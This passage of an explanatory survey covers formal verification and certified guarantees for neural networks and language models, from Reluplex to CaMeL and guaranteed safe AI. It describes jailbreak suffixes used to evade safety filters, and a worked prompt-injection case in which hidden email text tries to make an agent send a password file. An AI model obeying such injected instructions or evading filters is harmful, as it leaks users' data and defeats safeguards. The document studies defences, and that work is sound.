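Suppose that a jailbreak earns a criminal $1,000 a day, that one person would need ten days on average to find one, and that hiring this person costs $2,000. Then *vr*/*c* is 0.05. If the maker finds such flaws by itself in ten days on average, it has to repair exploited ones within two days on average to make the attack unprofitable. If it repairs them within one day on average, it can take 20 days on average to find flaws by itself. Quick repair can make up for slow discovery, which favours makers who run models on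 their own servers. Majumdar and Chavan did not fit their model to data on real attacks, and they note that a maker may find it cheaper to accept some losses than to pay for complete deterrence.

In the model, an attack earns money for as long as it works, but some attackers need it to work only once. For example, someone who gets instructions for making a weapon still has them if the system's maker closes the account an hour later. If a single success is worth a fixed amount *V*, the same reasoning gives the condition *m* ≥ *Vr*/*c*, which doesn't depend on the speed of repair.

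## Guarantees for learned systems, 2017–2026

Quick repair does not stop an attacker who needs to succeed only once. To stop one, the maker of a learned system would have to know before release that no attack of a given kind can work. Researchers can prove this for small networks, and for some larger ones if the kind of attack is narrow enough. For language models, the strongest guarantees so far cover the ordinary software around the model.

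### Checking every case

In most neural networks, each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, and applies a simple function to the total. A very common function, ReLU, leaves a positive total alone and replaces a negative one with zero. If we knew which totals were positive, the whole network would reduce to a linear formula, which computers can analyze quickly.

If we don't know whether a ReLU unit's input is positive, a proof may have to consider both possibilities. For example, we might want to prove that the output of a tiny network, ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), never exceeds 1 when *x* is between −1 and 1. A checker that treats each unit separately, like the range checker for small programs, finds that both units lie between 0 and 1, so it can show only that the output is at most 2. Considering two cases gives the proof we want. If *x* is positive, the second unit outputs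 zero and the network outputs *x*. Otherwise, the first unit outputs zero and the network outputs −*x*. Both are at most 1. A network with 300 units might need 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) presented a program that avoids nearly all of these cases. It searches for an input that breaks a given rule. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear problems, by letting some units temporarily have values that ReLU would not produce and then correcting them one at a time. It splits the problem into two cases only if it has had to correct the same unit five times. Each split also narrows the possible ranges of other units, which often settles whether their totals are positive. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest. If every case ends in a contradiction, no input breaks the rule.

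Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had been looking up the best manoeuvre in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, and were exploring whether 45 networks, which fit into 3 megabytes, could replace it. Each network has 300 ReLU units. It takes five numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to "strong right". Engineers had previously tested such systems in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give bad advice on an input between the ones they tried.

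Katz and colleagues checked ten rules, some on many of the networks and some on only one. They proved two of the rules for 42 networks each. Under both rules, a network must never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. These 84 proofs took a little over 11 hours in total. Another rule took more than four days for 41 networks, and Reluplex ran out of time on four more. Reluplex also found an input for which one network's advice disagreed with the original table, an error that retraining was meant to fix.

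In one case the rule turned out to be wrong. It required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and slow, and 35 networks violated it. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, and this behaviour was later judged acceptable. So experts wrote a requirement they did not really want, even for a system with five inputs.

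Reluplex can also prove that small changes to an input never alter the advice. For one of five inputs that Katz and colleagues tried, it found a change of up to 0.05 in the input values that altered the advice, and proved that no change of up to 0.025 did. Larger ranges take much longer to check. For another input, the proof took six seconds for changes of up to 0.01 and four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

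The proofs about ACAS Xu show that a learned system can obey a precise rule on every input the rule covers. The guarantee was slightly weaker than seL4's, because Reluplex used rounded arithmetic and Katz and colleagues could only monitor the rounding errors. Their ten rules also define far less of what the networks should do than seL4's specification does for the kernel.

### Why some networks are hard to check

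Katz and colleagues also proved that checking networks is NP-complete, by showing how to turn any 3-SAT problem into a question about a network. A 3-SAT problem has variables that can be true or false, and clauses such as "*x*₁ or *x*₂ or not *x*₃". The task is to decide whether some choice of values makes every clause true.

1. Each variable becomes an input, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not *x*" becomes 1 − *x*.
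2. Each clause becomes a unit that calculates *y* = 1 − ReLU(1 − (*q*₁ + *q*₂ + *q*₃)), where the three *q*s are the parts of the clause. If all three are 0, *y* is 0. If at least one is 1, *y* is 1, however many of the others are 1 too.
3. The network's output is the sum of all the *y*s. With *n* clauses, it reaches *n* only if every clause is true.
4. Anyone who can tell whether the output ever reaches *n* has therefore solved the 3-SAT problem.

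(Real inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, so the full proof adds units that force them very close to 0 or 1.) Once somebody has found an input that breaks a rule, it is easy to confirm by running the network. Together these two facts make the problem NP-complete, so a fast method for all networks would also give fast methods for 3-SAT and thousands of other problems. Nobody knows whether such methods exist.

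Until October 2026, many computer scientists believed the stronger Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve the hardest 3-SAT problems grows exponentially with the number of variables. The translation above turns a 3-SAT problem into a network of roughly proportional size, so the hypothesis implied that checking the hardest networks also takes exponential time. As Lance Fortnow recounted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof.

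Checking networks is still NP-complete, because the translation doesn't depend on the hypothesis. A common reason for thinking that it must take exponential time is gone, but that doesn't make verification fast. A straightforward translation in the other direction, from one ACAS Xu network with its 13,000 or so weights to a 3-SAT problem, would need hundreds of thousands of variables. A method that takes 2^(*n*/log₂ *n*) steps for *n* variables is fast enough to refute the hypothesis, but for 400,000 variables it would take more than 2^21,000 steps, far more than the 2^300 cases we started with.

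### How large the networks have become

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the yearly competition for such tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. It had 3,618 problems about 553 networks, and the ACAS Xu networks were still among them. The largest network, an image classifier called VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. The largest openly available language models have about a trillion parameters, about 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16.

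The number of parameters is only a rough guide to how hard a network is to verify. One set of networks has up to 68 million parameters but just five inputs. VGGNet16 has about 150,000 inputs, and its 18 problems had an average time limit of 20 minutes. A large network's presence in the competition doesn't show that anyone proved anything about it, since a tool that runs out of time scores nothing. A typical problem about an image classifier covers small changes to a single picture, so even a complete set of proofs would leave every other picture unchecked.

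A tool earns 10 points for a right answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. The organisers don't know the right answer to most problems, so they can detect a false claim of proof only if another tool finds a genuine counterexample. A group led by the University of Illinois won with α,β-CROWN. Second place went to Vibecheck, which two developers at Stony Brook University built in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. AI is therefore reducing the work needed to build verification tools, as it did for proofs about software. But users have to place more trust in a tool that only answers "proved" than in a proof that an independent checker can examine.

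Rounding also causes trouble. Many tools reason about exact numbers, but computers round them, sometimes differently from one another. An input very close to the limit can therefore obey a rule in exact arithmetic but break it on a real computer. For 2026 the organisers chose one reference program to run all the networks, which makes the results reproducible. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't settle what the answer would be on another computer.

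### Protection by adding noise

Exact checking has to account for every unit in a network, so it gets harder as networks grow. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) described a method that provides certified robustness, a proof that no input change within a stated size alters a learned system's answer. The method works for a network of any size and doesn't require examining its internal units.

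The method turns an ordinary classifier into a "smoothed" one. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) defines the smoothed classifier's answer as the label the original is most likely to give after somebody adds random noise to the picture. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ for each colour value. Let *p*_A be the probability of the most likely label and *p*_B that of the runner-up. The answer then stays the same for every change smaller than

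*R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B))

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability *p*, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. If σ is 0.5, *p*_A is 0.99 and *p*_B is 0.01, then *R* is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

The formula comes from the case where the original classifier separates stop signs from everything else by a flat boundary. If the noise carries a picture across the boundary only 1% of the time, the picture must be 2.33 standard deviations away from it, a distance of 1.16. The most likely label changes only when half of the noisy copies land on the other side, so an attacker has to push the picture all the way to the boundary. Real boundaries are not flat, but Cohen and colleagues proved that no other shape is worse for the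 defender, so the attacker always has to push at least that far.

Unlike most random tests, these provide a guarantee against an attacker who chooses the input, because the defender adds the noise after the attacker has chosen. The defender has to estimate *p*_A from a sample of noisy copies, so there is a small chance that the certificate is wrong. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% sure that *p*_A is at least 0.99993, which gives an *R* of about 1.9 for the same σ. A million copies would raise *R* only to about 2.2.

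The best-known result of Cohen and colleagues was a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet, the collection of varied photographs, for changes smaller than 0.5. This means that for about half of the test pictures, the smoothed classifier gave the right label and no change of that size could alter it. At the time, nobody had shown that any other certified defence was feasible on ImageNet.

But 0.5 is a small distance for pictures of this size, which have about 150,000 colour values. If an attacker changes each value by one step on the usual 256-step scale, which few people would notice, the total change is √150,000 ÷ 255, or about 1.5, three times the certified limit. A defender can certify a larger radius by adding more noise, but the original classifier then makes more mistakes because the pictures are harder to recognise.

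A certificate also shows only that an answer is stable, not that it is right. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* uses the same procedure to assess attacks. It starts with an altered picture that the smoothed classifier gets wrong, and measures the attack's strength by the distance around that picture within which the wrong answer is certified not to change.

### Rules about pixels and rules about harm

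A rule about small changes is easy to write down, and a computer can check it, because it doesn't have to define what a picture shows, such as a stop sign. It only requires the classifier to give the same answer, right or wrong, for every picture within a certain distance of the original.

No similar distance separates harmful answers from harmless ones. Adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning, while a complete paraphrase may leave it unchanged. An explanation of how a pesticide affects the nerves may be harmful or harmless, depending on who is asking and what they already know. An attacker can also split a dangerous question into several harmless ones and combine the answers. A proof requires a formula that sorts every possible answer into acceptable and unacceptable, and people disagree about where many answers belong.

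Makers can, however, prove narrower guarantees for text. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), Aounon Kumar and colleagues studied attackers who add a string of nonsense to the end of a forbidden request so that a filter no longer flags it. Their method runs the filter on the whole text, then with the last token removed, then the last two, and so on up to some limit. If the filter flags any of these versions as harmful, the system refuses. When the nonsense is no longer than the limit, one of the versions is the original request, so the system will refuse if the filter would have flagged that request on its own.

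The proof holds however cleverly the attacker writes the ending. But it depends on how the filter judges the original request, which nobody has proved anything about, and the attacker can still paraphrase that request. The method also flags more harmless texts as harmful, because the filter gets many chances to raise a false alarm.

### Proofs from a network's inner workings

If researchers understood how a network reaches its answers, they might be able to prove more about it without trying every case. Jason Gross and colleagues tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what algorithm a network's weights carry out. The team trained 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to pick the largest of a few numbers.

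Suppose a network has to pick the largest of four numbers, each from 0 to 63. A computer can try all 16.8 million combinations and count the mistakes, which proves how accurate the network is. With 20 numbers there would be about 10^36 combinations, too many to try. But if the network works by attending mostly to the largest number and copying it, a proof can use that. Roughly, it has to show that the larger number in each pair of possible values gets enough extra attention, and there are only 2,016 pairs.

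Gross and colleagues wrote 102 such proof strategies and compared each proof's length with the accuracy it guaranteed. They found that shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the network, and that a more faithful account of its workings gave a better guarantee.

The main obstacle was "compounding structureless errors". The trained weights carry out the algorithm only approximately, and the deviations look like random noise. In practice these errors mostly cancel out, but a short proof can't cover every combination, so it has to allow for all of them pushing in the same direction. With 10,000 independent errors of equal size, the worst case is about 100 times the typical one. Small changes to the pixels of a picture show a similar gap between random and worst-case effects. Larger networks have many more places for such errors to build up. Picking the largest number also has an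 obvious specification, unlike a chatbot's task, so even much better proofs of this kind would not settle what to prove about a chatbot.

### Forecasts of rare answers

Developers who can't prove that a model will never give a certain answer may still want to know how often it will. Erik Jones and colleagues tried to predict this from a test much smaller than the model's eventual use in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). A model might behave well on a thousand test prompts and still give dangerous instructions once millions of people use it.

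One method estimates the probability of a bad answer to each test prompt, even when that probability is far too small to observe directly. A language model assigns a probability to every token, so the probability of a particular answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The method then extrapolates from the prompts with the highest probabilities of a bad answer.

The forecasts rely on a pattern from the statistics of extreme values. If *p* is the highest probability of a behaviour among *n* prompts, −ln(−ln *p*) grows roughly linearly with ln *n*. This means that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides the exponent of *p* by about the same factor. Suppose the highest probability is one in 10^12 among 100 prompts and one in 10^6 among 1,000, so the exponent has halved. The forecast is then one in 1,000 for 10,000 prompts and about one in 32 for 100,000. A behaviour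 that looks negligible in a test can therefore become likely quite suddenly as the number of prompts grows.

The forecasts covered up to a thousand times as many prompts as the test had used. In experiments on misuse, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn a developer that a release would be reckless, but that error is large when deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

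A forecast shares one weakness with failure-free testing of ordinary software, since both assume that future inputs will resemble those in the test. The method might still be useful against attackers if the test prompts came from people trying to break the model and later attackers used similar methods.

### Guarding what an agent does

A maker can also assume that the model will sometimes be fooled, and limit the consequences. Boeing's engineers did something similar when they left the helicopter's camera software unproved and relied on seL4 to contain it. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, applied the idea to AI agents in a system called CaMeL.

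CaMeL builds on a proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to use two language models. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), one model receives the user's request and plans what to do, while the other processes untrusted material. CaMeL adds an interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out the plan and tracks where each piece of data came from and who may read it.

Suppose Ann asks her agent to send Bob the document he requested in his last email. An attacker has hidden an instruction in that email for the agent to send Ann's password file to a different address.

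1. The planning model reads Ann's request, but not the email, and writes a short program:

```
email = last_email_from("bob@example.com")
name  = ask_reader("Which document does Bob want?", email)
file  = find_file(name)
send(to="bob@example.com", attachment=file)
```

2. The interpreter fetches the email and labels it as coming from outside.
3. The second model reads the email and answers the question. The hidden text may fool it, but it has no tools and can't change the program. All it can do is return the wrong name, such as "passwords".
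4. The interpreter finds the file with that name. Its label shows that only Ann may read it.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter applies a policy, a small piece of ordinary code that either allows or denies the action. In this case the policy requires that the recipient be allowed to read the attachment. Bob isn't, so the interpreter refuses to send it.

Separating the two models protects the address and the order of the steps, since both come from Ann's request. The agent also needs the labels because the attacker can still influence the data that the steps use. Without the labels, the agent would have sent Bob the password file, and an attacker who could read Bob's email would have got it.

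Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of tasks for agents that use email, banking and similar tools, with prompt injections planted in the data. The agent completed 77% of the tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. Part of this modest loss is hard to avoid, because a planner that never sees the data can't handle a request such as "do whatever Bob's email asks".

This guarantee differs from a high score against known attacks because text in an email, however persuasive, can't add a step to the plan or get data past the policies. An attacker therefore gains nothing by trying new wordings. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that the system treats the model as a black box, so it can protect agents whose makers have no access to the model's internals. A sandbox that only restricts which services an agent may use is weaker, because if it permits email, an injected instruction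 can still make the agent send out secrets in a plausible message.

CaMeL's proof assumes that the interpreter is correct, the labels are right, and someone has written policies that match what the user wants. Plans are written in a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* warns that features inherited from Python make plans hard to analyse in advance and prevent strong guarantees about where information flows. It recommends a new language designed for security. *CaMeLoT* proposes verifying plans with temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events. CaMeL itself applies each policy only when the agent is about to use a tool, so it may stop a plan halfway through.

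CaMeL does not try to prevent every attack. If Ann asks for a summary of the email, the hidden text can make the second model write a false one, and reading it breaks no policy. An attacker may also learn something indirectly, for example from how many times the agent opens a web page. CaMeL does nothing about jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker and the answer itself is harmful.

Researchers are also trying to verify the software that runs the models, which is ordinary code. Many customers' requests may share one processor, so a flaw in this software could let one customer read another's conversation. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a new project at Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL to build serving software with machine-checked proofs. The proofs could rule out leaks between customers, but they would not show whether the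 model's answers are true or safe.

Experts seem to consider this kind of work important, but not the top priority. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues consulted more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research for *AI Security Priorities* (2026). Proofs that an AI system can't take specific dangerous actions, such as copying data out without permission, came ninth in importance, and permission systems for agents came third. The sample is small, and the paper discloses that two of the companies involved sell related services.

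### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues wanted guarantees about an AI system's effects on the world as well as its use of tools. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) argues that society already demands high safety standards for critical infrastructure and should demand at least as much of AI systems that could do comparable damage. Above some level of risk, developers would have to show that their system is safe before using it.

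The proposal has three parts: a mathematical model of the world the system acts on, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to that model.

This is already possible in principle for some machines. Suppose a network controls the pump of a water tank whose level must stay between 1 and 3 metres. The world model describes how the level and the flow change each second. A proof could use a function *V* of the level and the flow, chosen so that *V* is at most 1 only when the level is safe. If *V* starts at or below 1, and no single step can take it from there to above 1, the level stays safe for as long as the system runs. Finding a suitable *V* may be hard, but an AI can search for one, and a checker has to examine only a single step. The 2026 verification competition included problems of this general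 type, for networks with at most a few thousand parameters and at most six inputs.

Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, not the world. The proof for the water tank is worthless if a valve sticks and the model doesn't include sticking valves. Dickson argued that the AI threats people fear most involve far more complicated systems. Proving a DNA sequence harmless would require an accurate model of its effects in the human body, which nobody has. Even with a perfect model, nobody could measure the present state of a body or a city in enough detail to use it. People who receive a proof about a machine would also have to keep inspecting the machine to make sure it still matched the model.

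*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR AI, describes the same gap between a program and the real world. It also describes a gap between a specification and the properties people care about.

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI can answer that a world model can allow for a range of possibilities, and that the specification can limit the probability of harm instead of forbidding it outright. That works for the water tank, where engineers know roughly how often valves stick. It's less convincing for an AI that can act on people and markets, because the probability would come from the same model whose accuracy is in doubt. Dickson's argument still leaves room for useful guarantees. An engineer can prove, without modelling the human body, that a laboratory's machine makes only sequences from an approved list, but the guarantee is useful only if somebody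 can be trusted to draw up the list.

The British research agency ARIA has funded the idea since 2024. Its programme originally aimed to show that AI could be useful under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does. In a revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on this has become less likely. AI had also advanced faster than ARIA expected, so the agency moved £18 million from fine-tuning its own models to tools that let AI agents produce and check proofs.

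The programme now puts cybersecurity first, though it still covers uses such as balancing electricity grids. Dickson's objection is weakest for cybersecurity, because people designed the processors and programs that the proofs have to model. Ammann doesn't say that guarantees about the wider world have proved impossible.
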